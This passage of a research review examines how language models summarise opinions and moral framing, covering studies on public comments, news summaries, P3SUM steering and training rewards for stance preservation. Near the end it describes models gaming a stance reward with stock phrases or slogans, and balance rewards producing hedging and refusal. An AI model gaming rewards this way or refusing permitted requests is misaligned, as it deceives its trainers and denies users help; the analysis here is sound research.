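The 1.4% figure exaggerates the disagreement. For one comment, the labels under one prompt were "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". The researchers classed this as deep disagreement, but an official would get much the same idea from all four labels. The results with fixed categories are more informative, because the models could not differ only in wording. They still gave different arguments for most comments, although some of the categories overlap, such as "Nutrition" and "Health".

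How well a model identifies which side a comment takes is a poor guide to how well it identifies the comment's argument. When the models could answer in their own words, Mistral Medium was the best of the four at identifying support or opposition. But with fixed categories, it matched the human label for the argument only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini. An agency that tested models only on support and opposition could pick the one worst at reporting people's reasons.

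Different reasons for opposing a rule can lead to different policies. A convenience store worker opposed a rule that would require stores to keep set quantities of perishable food on display, because much of it would spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this objection "small store burden" and Gemini labeled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but the first suggests an exemption for small stores and the second suggests changing the display requirement for all stores.

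In a smaller test, an annotator labeled 40 of the comments, then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. One comment supported the rule because millions of families could not improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator first wrote that the rule would improve the health of "less-affluent people". After reading a passage that one of the models had quoted, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed the label to "population health outcomes". The new label is accurate and covers more of the comment, but it no longer mentions the disadvantaged group the comment was about. This is a single case, and the annotator saw the change as an improvement, but it shows that a passage quoted by a model can influence how a human reviewer labels a comment.

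Najera and colleagues recommend keeping the labels from several models and having people read the comments that the models label differently. This would help with comments that make several arguments at once. It would not catch mistakes that all the models make, and it does not measure whether the models mislabel the arguments of one side or group more often.

The number of comments that make an argument can also overstate how many people thought of it independently. About 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine form letters. An argument in only two personal letters could look negligible beside one that a campaign had copied a hundred times, even though a similar number of people might have thought of each one themselves. An agency has to decide how to weigh form letters before it can say which views are in the minority.

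### Extracting each view before writing

When summarizing many opinions, a language model usually identifies each person's view, combines the views and words the result in one step. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separated these tasks and tested the method on reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film.

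A model first reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing. A program that doesn't use a language model then considers every possible overall verdict, measures how far each one is from each critic's record, and picks the verdict with the least total disagreement. Finally, a language model turns the verdict on each aspect into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

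How the program totals disagreement determines what happens to minority opinions. Suppose two critics like both the plot and the acting, and a third dislikes both. Calling both good contradicts the third critic twice, for a total of 2. Calling the plot good and the acting bad contradicts each critic once, for a total of 3. Calling both bad contradicts the first two critics twice each, for a total of 4. If the program adds up the contradictions and picks the smallest total, it will call both good, and the third critic's opinion disappears. Although Aghaebe and colleagues present the method as an alternative to majority voting, adding up contradictions gives the majority's verdict on every aspect.

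The program could instead minimize its largest disagreement with any one critic. Calling both aspects good or both bad would contradict someone twice, while calling one good and the other bad would contradict nobody more than once. The two mixed verdicts would tie, and averaging them would make both aspects "mixed". This rule protects the third critic but gives that critic as much influence as the other two combined. Neither rule would report that two critics liked the film and one did not, which might be what a reader most wants to know.

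The researchers compared their method with one in which a model reads all the reviews and combines them as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 0 to 10. The table shows its scores for covering the critics' opinions and for showing where they disagreed.

| Model writing the summary | Coverage: all reviews at once | Coverage: views extracted first | Disagreement: all reviews at once | Disagreement: views extracted first |
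|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method greatly helped the two Llama models, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. The researchers conclude that it makes results less dependent on a model's size, but Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, did well without it. The Llama models seem to have scored low partly because they didn't do the task at all. In the published example, both produced computer code or instructions instead of a summary. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, also read all the reviews for the small models, which only had to join seven short verdicts into a paragraph.

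The scores for showing disagreement are also hard to reconcile with how the method works. The published prompt for the writing step describes each aspect as either positive or negative, so a model that follows it cannot report that critics were split on the plot. In the published example, all five summaries written from extracted views contrast strong performances with a weak plot, but none says that critics disagreed. When GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B read all the reviews at once, their summaries mentioned praise from some critics. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between aspects of the film instead of disagreement between critics.

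Nobody has shown that this method works for moral or political views, which are harder to reduce to a list of positive and negative marks. Recording the churchgoer as "against easier divorce" would leave out her reason. The results for public comments suggest that models would extract people's positions fairly reliably, but their reasons much less so. Extraction is also a form of restatement, so views could drift before the program combines them.

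Whatever the merging rule, extraction does have the advantage of producing a record for each person, which that person or an official can check against the original comment. For a public consultation, it would make sense to keep these records and skip the merging. Each record could include a short quotation giving the person's reason, and a program could check the quotation against the comment and count the people on each side. The model would then write from those counts, for example that 90 residents wanted easier divorce and ten did not, some of the ten because they believe that marriage is made by God.

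## Prompts that keep moral language in summaries

In 2002 the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that environmental groups were protesting against an American climate plan, and quoted them as saying "We cannot accept it by any means." The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would not show whether the groups found the plan ineffective or wrong. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) use this article in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* to argue that summaries should keep moral framing, which is wording that presents an event or act as right or wrong. They tested five prompts and found that giving the model a list of moral words to keep worked better than just asking it to keep the framing. But ordinary readers noticed only a small improvement, and some prompts seem to have led the model to add moral judgments that were not in the source article.

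### The articles and the five prompts

The articles come from *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 400 English-language news articles. Five students marked every word that names an event, then decided whether the author or the person quoted presented it as right or wrong. They found moral judgments about roughly 21% of the 45,199 events and gave each of those events one of ten labels. The labels are the positive and negative sides of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

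These labels can show differences between outlets. Two articles in the dataset cover the same campaign ad by Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. The left-leaning article quotes gay Republicans who support "equality", which the students labeled as fairness. The right-leaning article repeats Perry's claims that President Obama was waging a "war" on religion, which they labeled as degradation, and that Perry would "defend" faith, which they labeled as purity.

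However, people often disagree about which words are moral. All five students labeled the same 25 articles, and their agreement on whether an event was moral averaged a kappa of only 0.53. Each of the other 375 articles was labeled by only one student, so for most articles "the moral words" are the ones that one person noticed.

All five prompts ask for a summary of at most 200 words. The plain prompt asks for nothing else. The direct prompt also asks the model to preserve "the moral framing that the author gave" to the text. The other three prompts extend the direct one with a list of moral words and ask the model to keep as many as possible. They differ in where the list comes from:

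- the summarizing model, which picks out the words before it writes
- a classifier, which is a smaller model (Llama-3-8B) that the researchers trained on the students' labels
- the students' labels for that article.

The third list would not exist for a new article, but the researchers included it to see how well the approach could work with human help. They also told the model that it was "a moral expert" as well as a news summarizer in every prompt except the plain one, so any advantage over the plain prompt could come partly from that phrase.

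Liscio and colleagues set aside 60 articles with a mix of sources, topics and political leanings for testing, and trained the classifier on the rest. They tested three open-weight models: Llama-3-70B, Cohere's Command R+, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Yoo and Shin also used. Each model summarized each article five times per prompt. Llama-3-70B did best on automated checks of summary quality, so the researchers asked people to rate only its summaries.

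### Counting moral words

The first measure, the moral count, is how many of an article's labeled moral words also appear in the summary, counting different forms of a word once. The test articles contained an average of 19.08 labeled moral words.

The second measure, moral divergence, compares the mix of labels. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of the article's moral words that have label *k*, *q*<sub>k</sub> the same share for the summary, and *m*<sub>k</sub> the average of the two. Then

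moral divergence = ½ Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log(*p*<sub>k</sub>/*m*<sub>k</sub>) + ½ Σ *q*<sub>k</sub> log(*q*<sub>k</sub>/*m*<sub>k</sub>).

Suppose half of an article's moral words are about harm and half are about authority. If the summary keeps only the words about harm, the divergence is 0.31 (using base-2 logarithms). If it keeps half the words of each kind, the divergence is 0, even though half of the moral language is missing.

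The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B on the 60 test articles.

| Prompt | Moral words kept | Share of the article's moral words | Moral divergence | Summary length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 31% | 0.26 | 153 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 34% | 0.24 | 161 |
| Model's own list | 7.31 | 38% | 0.23 | 152 |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 46% | 0.21 | 174 |
| Human list | 10.02 | 53% | 0.17 | 175 |

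The prompts ranked in the same order for the other two models. The lists did little harm to the summaries' accuracy on automated checks. The direct prompt scored slightly worse than the others on most of these checks.

Longer summaries have room for more moral words, but length explains only part of the improvement. With the classifier's list, summaries were 14% longer than with the plain prompt and kept 50% more moral words. With the direct prompt, they were about 5% longer and kept 11% more, so length could account for about half of that gain.

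The figure for the human list is partly circular, because the model received the same words that the researchers then counted. The figure for the model's own list may be too low, because the researchers did not count moral words that the students had not marked. How well a list matches the students' labels can be scored from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missing and extra words. Llama-3-70B's own lists scored 22.3 and the classifier's scored 47.2. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable choices. In the Kyodo article, a model listed "regrettable", from the protesters' statement. The researchers count this as a mistake, but a reader could easily take the word as moral criticism.

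Moral divergence adds less evidence than it seems to. Six words picked at random from an article will usually match its mix of labels less closely than ten would. The divergence should therefore fall as the model keeps more words, even if the model doesn't favor any kind of moral language. Comparing each summary with random selections of the same size would show whether the divergence reflects more than the number of words kept.

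Both measures are also poor tests of whether summaries keep religious or patriotic language. Loyalty, betrayal, purity and degradation together make up only 4% of the labels in the dataset, so a model could drop every word with those labels and barely change the averages.

### What readers and experts noticed

Sixty-two people in the United States read two articles each. They highlighted the passages that seemed morally framed, then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each summary preserved each passage. Two people rated the summaries of each article. Eight media and communication researchers, most of them doctoral students or postdocs, also rated summaries of 24 articles. They gave each summary a single score for how well it preserved the article's moral framing, without knowing which prompt had produced it.

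| Prompt | Crowd score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.15 ± 0.66 | 2.83 ± 1.03 |
| Direct | 3.22 ± 0.70 | 3.46 ± 0.96 |
| Model's own list | 3.20 ± 0.74 | 3.67 ± 0.90 |
| Classifier's list | 3.40 ± 0.67 | 3.96 ± 0.79 |
| Human list | 3.33 ± 0.64 | 3.71 ± 0.98 |

The ± figures show how much the scores varied. In the crowd's ratings, the best prompt beat the plain one by only a quarter of a point. The prompt with the classifier's list and the one with the human list each did significantly better than the other three (p = 0.006 to 0.037), but the direct prompt did not do significantly better than the plain one (p = 0.323).

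The researchers compared ten pairs of prompts and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The strictest common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and none of the crowd results would meet it. That correction may be too harsh here, because the comparisons overlap and both lists did better than all three alternatives. The lists probably help a little, but this is not firmly established.

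The experts saw a larger difference. They rated the plain summaries significantly lower than all the others, and three of those four differences would pass the stricter threshold. The other four prompts did not differ significantly from one another. Simply asking for the moral framing raised the experts' scores by about 0.6 points but barely changed the crowd's. The two groups may differ because a summary can convey an article's overall judgment without including the particular passage a crowd worker highlighted. However, the expert sample is small, and only one expert rated each article.

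Neither group gave the human list a higher average score than the classifier's list, although the human list preserved more of the labeled words. The moral count also did not correlate significantly with the crowd's scores for individual articles. Crowd workers gave above-average scores to passages from which the summary had kept a labeled word, but those passages may have been central to the story, so any good summary would have covered them.

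Long lists may even make summaries worse. The human list typically had about 21 words, compared with 16 or 17 for the classifier's and 11 for the model's own. Among crowd workers who highlighted no more than three passages, the human list scored worst of all five prompts. Liscio and colleagues suspect that including so many words left less room for the main points.

A more basic problem is that a summary can keep a writer's words without keeping her argument. The churchgoer wrote that divorce is wrong and that no one has the right to undo a marriage. The summary "It is wrong to deny couples the right to undo a marriage" keeps "wrong", "right" and "undo" but reverses her view. It would score well on a count of retained words, even though a human reader would reject it.

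Longer quotations would be harder to misuse in this way. The three prompts with lists produced more quotations, averaging between 3.30 and 3.98 per summary compared with 1.15 in plain summaries, but some were only fragments. The protesters in the Kyodo article had called it "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand". In the summary written with the model's own list, they called the plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand.

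### The risk of added moral force

Whenever an expert scored two summaries of the same article differently, the researchers asked why and sorted the reasons into categories. Lost moral framing accounted for 57.9% of the comments on plain summaries, but only 2.4% of the comments on summaries made with the classifier's list. Of the comments on summaries made with the list, 68.3% praised the summary for matching the article's framing.

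The experts also complained about moral framing that the summaries had added. One summary called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign", and another added a phrase about "fair and respectful media representation of women in politics". Added criticism is worse for an author than softened criticism, because it attributes to her a judgment she never made.

These complaints made up 2.6% of comments on plain summaries and 2.4% with the classifier's list, but 14.3% with the direct prompt, 16.7% with the human list and 23.4% with the model's own list. Liscio and colleagues warn that models without proper guidance may project their own moral biases onto neutral passages. The phrase about women in politics could be an example. But the human list was the most detailed guidance and still led to many complaints, so a lack of guidance can't be the whole explanation.

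The numbers are also very small. The percentages work out to 11 complaints about additions for the model's own list, seven for the direct prompt, six for the human list and one each for the other two. The experts compared each summary with up to four others, so a single bad summary could account for four complaints, and the 11 complaints could come from as few as three summaries.

A request to preserve moral framing could plausibly still encourage a model to find some where there is none. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar error. It gave three newer models news articles and asked whether the wording, the way actors were presented or the order of information was slanted. Although the models were told there might be no problem, Kimi-K2.6 reported one in 75% of the articles that had not been altered to add a slant, compared with 25% for Qwen-Plus and 17% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.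 A model that makes this kind of error while listing moral words would carry it into the summary.

Summaries can also gain framing when nobody asks for it. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 mostly older systems. The more capable models, including GPT-4 and Claude, often framed the news more than human writers did. A human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a system's summary described "a growing scandal". *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the framing changed from neutral to negative in between 7.3% and 8.6% of summaries of news interviews, and from negative to neutral in at least 8.9%. The plain prompt in the Liscio study may therefore have added more framing than the single complaint suggests,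 since the experts had so many losses to comment on.

The moral count misses moral words that a summary adds, because it includes only words that were already in the article. A better test would include articles with little or no moral language and count the moral words that appear only in their summaries. If a prompt made those summaries more judgmental, a news service would have to weigh that harm against the moral framing the prompt preserves in other summaries.

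### Which side loses its moral language

Liscio and colleagues show that plain summaries lose moral framing, but they do not break down their results by ideology, so they do not show that the loss favors the model's own politics. In AllSides' *News Is More Than Facts* (2026), Liscio described ordinary summaries as "diluting or shifting moral framing". The evidence is good for dilution but much weaker for a shift, because the only measure of the mix of moral concerns, moral divergence, tends to rise whenever a summary keeps fewer words.

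The dataset could be used to test directly whether summaries keep more moral language from some political positions than from others. Of its 400 articles, 180 are labeled left, center or right, with five articles from each position on each of 12 topics. The researchers suggest relating their results to the source's political bias in future work. They could also check whether the classifier's list works equally well for every position. The dataset contains only 90 words labeled purity and 99 labeled loyalty, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. If it misses such words, the prompt that did best with readers might do worst for religious and conservative writers.

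A larger study does break down changes by political side, though it doesn't measure moral language. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of American news from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and almost never added anger to the others. They softened praise of Republicans in 41.2% of the articles that contained it, but criticism of Republicans in only 22.6%. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% for praise and 33.3% for criticism.

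The tools were therefore more likely to soften an article that praised Republicans than one that criticized them. But critical articles outnumbered favorable ones by about five to one (4,203 to 835), so the tools softened more critical articles in total, and the difference in rates doesn't show that they made the news as a whole less favorable to Republicans. That difference may come partly from the articles themselves, since Xia and colleagues suggest that writers may express the two kinds of stance differently. For example, an article about criminal charges against a Republican may seem unfavorable because of facts that any summary has to include, while praise may depend on adjectives that are easy to drop. The results also varied by product. Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones (53% compared with 34%), while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides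 about equally.

Xia and colleagues count a more neutral summary as an improvement, whereas Liscio and colleagues count the loss of moral framing as a failure. Both can be right, depending on why someone reads the summary. Removing angry language may help a reader who wants to know what happened, but it doesn't help one who wants to know what a columnist thinks. Liscio and colleagues suggest offering readers both a neutral summary and one that keeps the moral framing.

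### Newer models

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the five prompts on newer models. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 social media posts into Polish and instructed it to "preserve tone exactly". Classifiers identified the posts' moral concerns almost as well in Polish as in English, with the largest gap for authority. This suggests that a capable model can keep moral content when it doesn't have to shorten the text. But Skórski trained a separate classifier for each language. If the translations had softened every moral post a little, the Polish classifier could have learned to recognize the softer wording, so the result doesn't show that the posts kept their full force. Skórski also didn't test a prompt without the tone instruction for comparison.

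Other results suggest that instructions have limits. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tried four prompts meant to make news summaries fairer. One asked models to preserve the articles' sentiment toward people and organizations. The prompts' effects varied by model, and none of the remedies the researchers tried fixed the mismatch in sentiment between articles and summaries. In the second part of his experiment, Liu had models rewrite the slanted articles with as little framing as possible. Even when the models had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, they undid only 7.1% of the recorded changes. Removing a slant is the reverse of preserving one, but both require a model to act on what it has recognized, which Liu's models often failed to do.

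A repeat of the Liscio experiment could therefore include a prompt for the model to check its draft against the article, as the reflection prompts did for assigned stances. The model should check who makes each judgment, what they judge and why, because a list of words doesn't record any of these.

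## Training a system to keep the author's political position

Besides prompting a model to keep the author's view, developers can build that goal into the way a system writes or into its training. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023, a different group from the one that studied assigned stances) built a news summarizer that adjusts each draft toward the article's political leaning as it writes. It kept that leaning slightly more often than other systems, but still lost it in almost half of its summaries.

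### How P3SUM steers a summary

Most language models write one word after another, so a classifier can't score the whole summary until the last word is written. P3SUM uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a rough guess at every word and improves the whole text over many passes. The researchers trained it by adding increasing amounts of random noise to real summaries and having it recover the original words. To write a new summary, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over 1,000 steps.

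At any point, the draft is a table of numbers, with a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position in the summary. Each step has four parts:

1. The model predicts a cleaner draft from the article and the noisy draft.
2. A political classifier estimates how likely it is that this draft has the same label as the article (left, center or right).
3. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small rise in each score would change that probability, and adjusts the scores to increase it.
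4. The program picks likely words from the adjusted scores, adds a smaller amount of noise and starts again.

The third part follows a simple rule:

new scores = old scores + λ × gradient of the probability of the article's label.

The number λ sets how strongly the classifier influences the word scores. Suppose an article on border policy is labeled "right", and at one point in the text the draft gives "undocumented" a score of 1.2 and "illegal" a score of 1.0. If "illegal" makes the classifier more confident that the text is right-leaning, its influence might change the scores to 1.1 and 1.3, so that "illegal" now scores higher. The model adapts the surrounding words in later steps. When the researchers set λ too high, the text became incoherent.

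The researchers fine-tuned their model to write summaries by training it further on new examples, which changed its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The political steering happens only while the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged. An operator can therefore swap in a better classifier without retraining the summarizer. An operator could also set a different target, and the researchers warn that someone could use the method to push summaries toward partisan extremes. The method is slow, and it requires access to the scores inside the model, which commercial chatbots generally don't offer.

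### What the steering achieved

The researchers used two measures. They counted left as −1, center as 0 and right as 1, then calculated

success rate = share of summaries with the same label as their article

stance distance = average size of the difference between the two labels.

If one summary keeps its article's label, another moves from center to right, and a third moves from right to left, the success rate is 1/3 and the stance distance is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

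The researchers tested P3SUM on three datasets: POLITICS, which contains political news with existing labels; CNN/DM, which contains news from CNN and the Daily Mail; and XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They compared it with three summarization systems (T5, BRIO and PEGASUS) and three general language models (Vicuna, Falcon and Llama 2). They ran each of these six models with and without an instruction to preserve the article's politics.

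| Dataset | P3SUM without steering | P3SUM with steering | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS | 33.7% | 54.4% | 53.5% (Vicuna, with the instruction) |
| CNN/DM | 39.5% | 55.3% | 48.7% (BRIO, without it) |
| XSum | 52.4% | 54.8% | 53.2% (Vicuna, without it) |

The paper's headline gain of 13.7% is relative. The absolute gain was 6.7 percentage points on CNN/DM, and 0.8 and 1.6 points on the other two datasets. The researchers acknowledge that not all CNN/DM articles are political, so the largest gain comes from a dataset where some labels mean little. On the dataset best suited to the question, an ordinary language model given a one-sentence instruction did almost as well as the trained system.

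Steering made a large difference to P3SUM. Without it, the success rate on POLITICS was about what random guessing among three labels would give. Steering therefore brought a model with 125 million parameters to the level of Vicuna, which has 7 billion. Nobody has shown how much it would improve a model that already summarizes well.

The instruction raised Falcon's success rate on CNN/DM from 40.8% to 46.6% but lowered it on POLITICS from 41.5% to 39.6%. Some failures were unrelated to politics. For one article, Vicuna returned only a copyright notice and Falcon returned an invitation to follow a reporter on Twitter. Both counted as failures to keep the article's position.

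The published stance distances for P3SUM, 0.28 to 0.33, can't be right under the paper's definition of distance. If 45.6% of summaries change label, and each change counts as at least 1, the average must be at least 0.456. Another table in the paper gives distances of 0.56 to 0.65, so the main table seems to show half the true values. Based on the larger figures, about 10% of P3SUM's summaries on POLITICS and 20% on XSum switched from left to right or from right to left.

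The steering seems to have done little harm to summary quality, as measured by ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. On CNN/DM, P3SUM scored 41.1 for single words and BRIO scored 46.2. P3SUM's score fell slightly, to 39.7, when the researchers turned the steering off, so the gap comes from the underlying model.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. An automated checker scored P3SUM's accuracy at 0.93 out of 1 on CNN/DM, but people who read 150 of its summaries from POLITICS judged only 49% to be faithful to the facts. One summary of an editorial about tax cuts described President Obama as someone "who has earned less than $250,000".

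### What left, center and right leave out

A political label gives even less information about a view than a stance score does. A summary could replace the churchgoer's reason for opposing divorce with a claim that divorce weakens the nation, and it would probably still be labeled right-leaning. It could also weaken her verdict considerably without changing the label. Many views, such as a Catholic bishop's opposition to both abortion and the death penalty, have no clear place on the left-right scale.

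The classifier also learned its labels from American political news, but XSum is British and some CNN/DM articles cover events outside the United States. One article described a shipwreck in the Mediterranean that killed about 900 migrants. The classifier labeled Falcon's summary of it "right", although the summary reported that an EU official had called the situation a humanitarian emergency and urged governments to help refugees.

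By the classifier's labels, 57% of the reference summaries in CNN/DM and 61% of those in XSum also changed the article's position, though many of these summaries were written by people. It seems more likely that the classifier is unreliable on short texts than that journalists change positions that often. If so, the researchers' finding that existing systems changed the position of more than half of the articles overstates the problem.

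Another weakness is that the same classifier both steers the summaries and scores them. Steering searches for words that change the classifier's output, but the experiment on content fuzzing showed that such words don't necessarily change what a reader would understand. A fair test needs a scorer that was not used to steer the summaries.

The human readers provide some of that independence. They judged that 59% of P3SUM's summaries kept the article's position, close to the classifier's 54%, so the steering probably does more than exploit the classifier's errors. But the readers and the classifier could have reached similar percentages while disagreeing about which summaries kept the position. The readers also rated only P3SUM, so their judgments can't show that it beat the baselines.

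Articles labeled "center" can show directional drift because their summaries can move either way. On average, BRIO's summaries of these articles moved to the right, while those from most of the general language models moved to the left. The same classifier scored all the summaries, so a constant error in its labels would not explain the opposite directions. The leftward movement matches the left-leaning answers that most models give to questionnaires, though the researchers didn't compare the two for each model.

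### Splitting the task instead of steering it

Another remedy changes the order of the work without changing the model. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model extracted what the summary attributed to each speaker, and a program compared this with the original speech.

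Most of the models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling them to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on this, and GPT-5 represented speakers less accurately with the instruction. The researchers then had the models summarize each speech separately, using a template for the issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations. In a more elaborate version, the models next summarized all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, before combining the results. This required no training and reduced the bias in every model.

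The step-by-step method did not remove the political differences. The Claude models represented left-of-center parties more completely than other parties, and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, showed a similar lean once the method had stopped it from ignoring most mid-debate speakers. The gap arose mainly because the models omitted arguments, not because they misstated them. Although the method summarizes every speech separately, it can still lose some parties' arguments when it combines the summaries.

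The size of the party gap is uncertain because the comparison measures similarity of meaning imperfectly. In the researchers' three-person example, a faithful summary scored 0.77, a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.56, and a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.50. A party whose speeches needed more rewording could therefore score lower without losing any of its views.

### When a model acquires the values it expresses

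Neither remedy changes the model's tendencies. To change them, developers need to know which part of training produces them. After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout both stages and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting the topic, neutral or opposed. The change between two copies is

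drift magnitude = later share of a stance − earlier share of that stance.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the training examples determined the direction of the change. When the smallest Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, its neutral share barely changed and its supportive share rose by 0.15. These changes were in line with the stances in each dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

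A model that learns from agreeable examples might pick up a habit of approval, which could explain some of the drift in rewritten tweets. This is a guess, because the experiment measured answers to questions, not restatements.

With two popular datasets, preference training changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which understates some of their results. One method, SimPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 0.27, and another, PPO, raised it by 0.20. The changes were generally smaller probably because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and rarely in values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values.

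To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, a third method, DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 0.53. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO changed almost nothing in either case, probably because it penalizes a model for moving far from where it started.

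If people compare two edits of a post and choose the smoother one, a model trained on their choices learns to edit smoothly. To train it to edit faithfully, a developer would need pairs of equally smooth edits in which one keeps the author's reason and the other replaces it. The pairs would have to come from both sides of each issue, or the model might learn to protect only one side's views.

### Fine-tuning for fair treatment

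A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fine-tuned a general assistant to restate opposing views faithfully. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) instead fine-tuned models on party manifestos to move the models' own opinions left or right. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models to represent several ideologies. This worked, but neighboring positions became harder to tell apart. A model with that problem could keep an author on the correct side and still confuse a moderate view with a strong one.

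*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) is the closest work. It tests models with matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified critique. The difference between the two answers is harder to defend than either answer alone.

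The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate scores rewarded balanced framing and direct help. Consistency of framing across paired requests rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training and GPT-5.5 scored them afterward. Using different judges gives better protection than P3SUM had against a model that only learns to produce answers its training judge scores highly, although two judges can share a bias.

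Most of this would be useful for training a model to edit, but the framing target would not. For each topic, the researchers generated a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. That makes sense when a user asks a question. When she asks for an edit of her own text, the model should keep her position, and rewarding the midpoint would train it to moderate her view. Someone training an editing model would need to score each restatement against its original, then check that texts from both sides kept their positions equally well.

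Training can also have unintended effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained models to like teams from the American South or from the coasts. The models' answers to many political questions changed, though in no clear partisan direction, and some answers became incoherent. Anyone who trains a model to edit faithfully should therefore test its other behavior.

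### Stance preservation as a reward

In their study of assigned stances, Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct target for future work. They would use the stance preservation rate, the share of stances left unchanged, as a reward in reinforcement learning. They have not tested this.

The reward has an obvious appeal, because a program can calculate it without human labels. It would also discourage the exaggeration of moderate views. If training taught GPT-5.4 to preserve every "agree" and "disagree" stance and changed nothing else, its rate would rise from 0.593 to

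(0.996 + 1 + 0.703 + 1 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.936.

But a model could achieve this with stock phrases, beginning every "agree" argument with "On balance, this is probably right" and every "disagree" argument with "On balance, this is probably wrong". These phrases don't break the experiment's rule against naming the assigned option. Some authors would welcome them, since a clear "on balance" is better than an exaggerated view. But the reward would be just as high if the rest of the argument had no substance.

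For strong views, the same pressure favors crude writing. Suppose a thoughtful argument against casinos admits that they create jobs, and the reader model labels it as strong opposition 70% of the time. It might give the same label to "Casinos destroy lives. Ban every one of them now" 99% of the time. The average rewards are 0.70 and 0.99, so training would make the second kind of argument more common. The model would learn to drop concessions, caveats and unusual reasons, because each can lead the reader model to pick the wrong label.

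In an editing tool, the churchgoer's statement might become "Divorce is always wrong, without exception." This would preserve her stance on divorce almost perfectly but omit her appeal to God. A restatement that kept that reason might earn a lower reward if it made the reader model's estimate of how strongly she felt less certain.

Phan and colleagues found that each of their two rewards encouraged a shortcut when used alone. Rewarding balance led to hedging and refusal, and rewarding helpfulness led to uncritical agreement with whatever the request assumed. In the part of training that rewarded balance, they therefore multiplied the score for balance by a second score for helpfulness, so that an unhelpful answer earned nothing however balanced it was. A reward for faithful editing could work in a similar way:

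reward = stance preserved × share of the author's reasons kept × share of the new text's claims that the author made.

The slogan about divorce would score 1 for stance but 0 for reasons, so its reward would be 0. If a fuller restatement scored 0.8 for stance, kept her only reason and added nothing, it would earn 0.8. The factor for added content would discourage a model from inventing caveats or supporting arguments.

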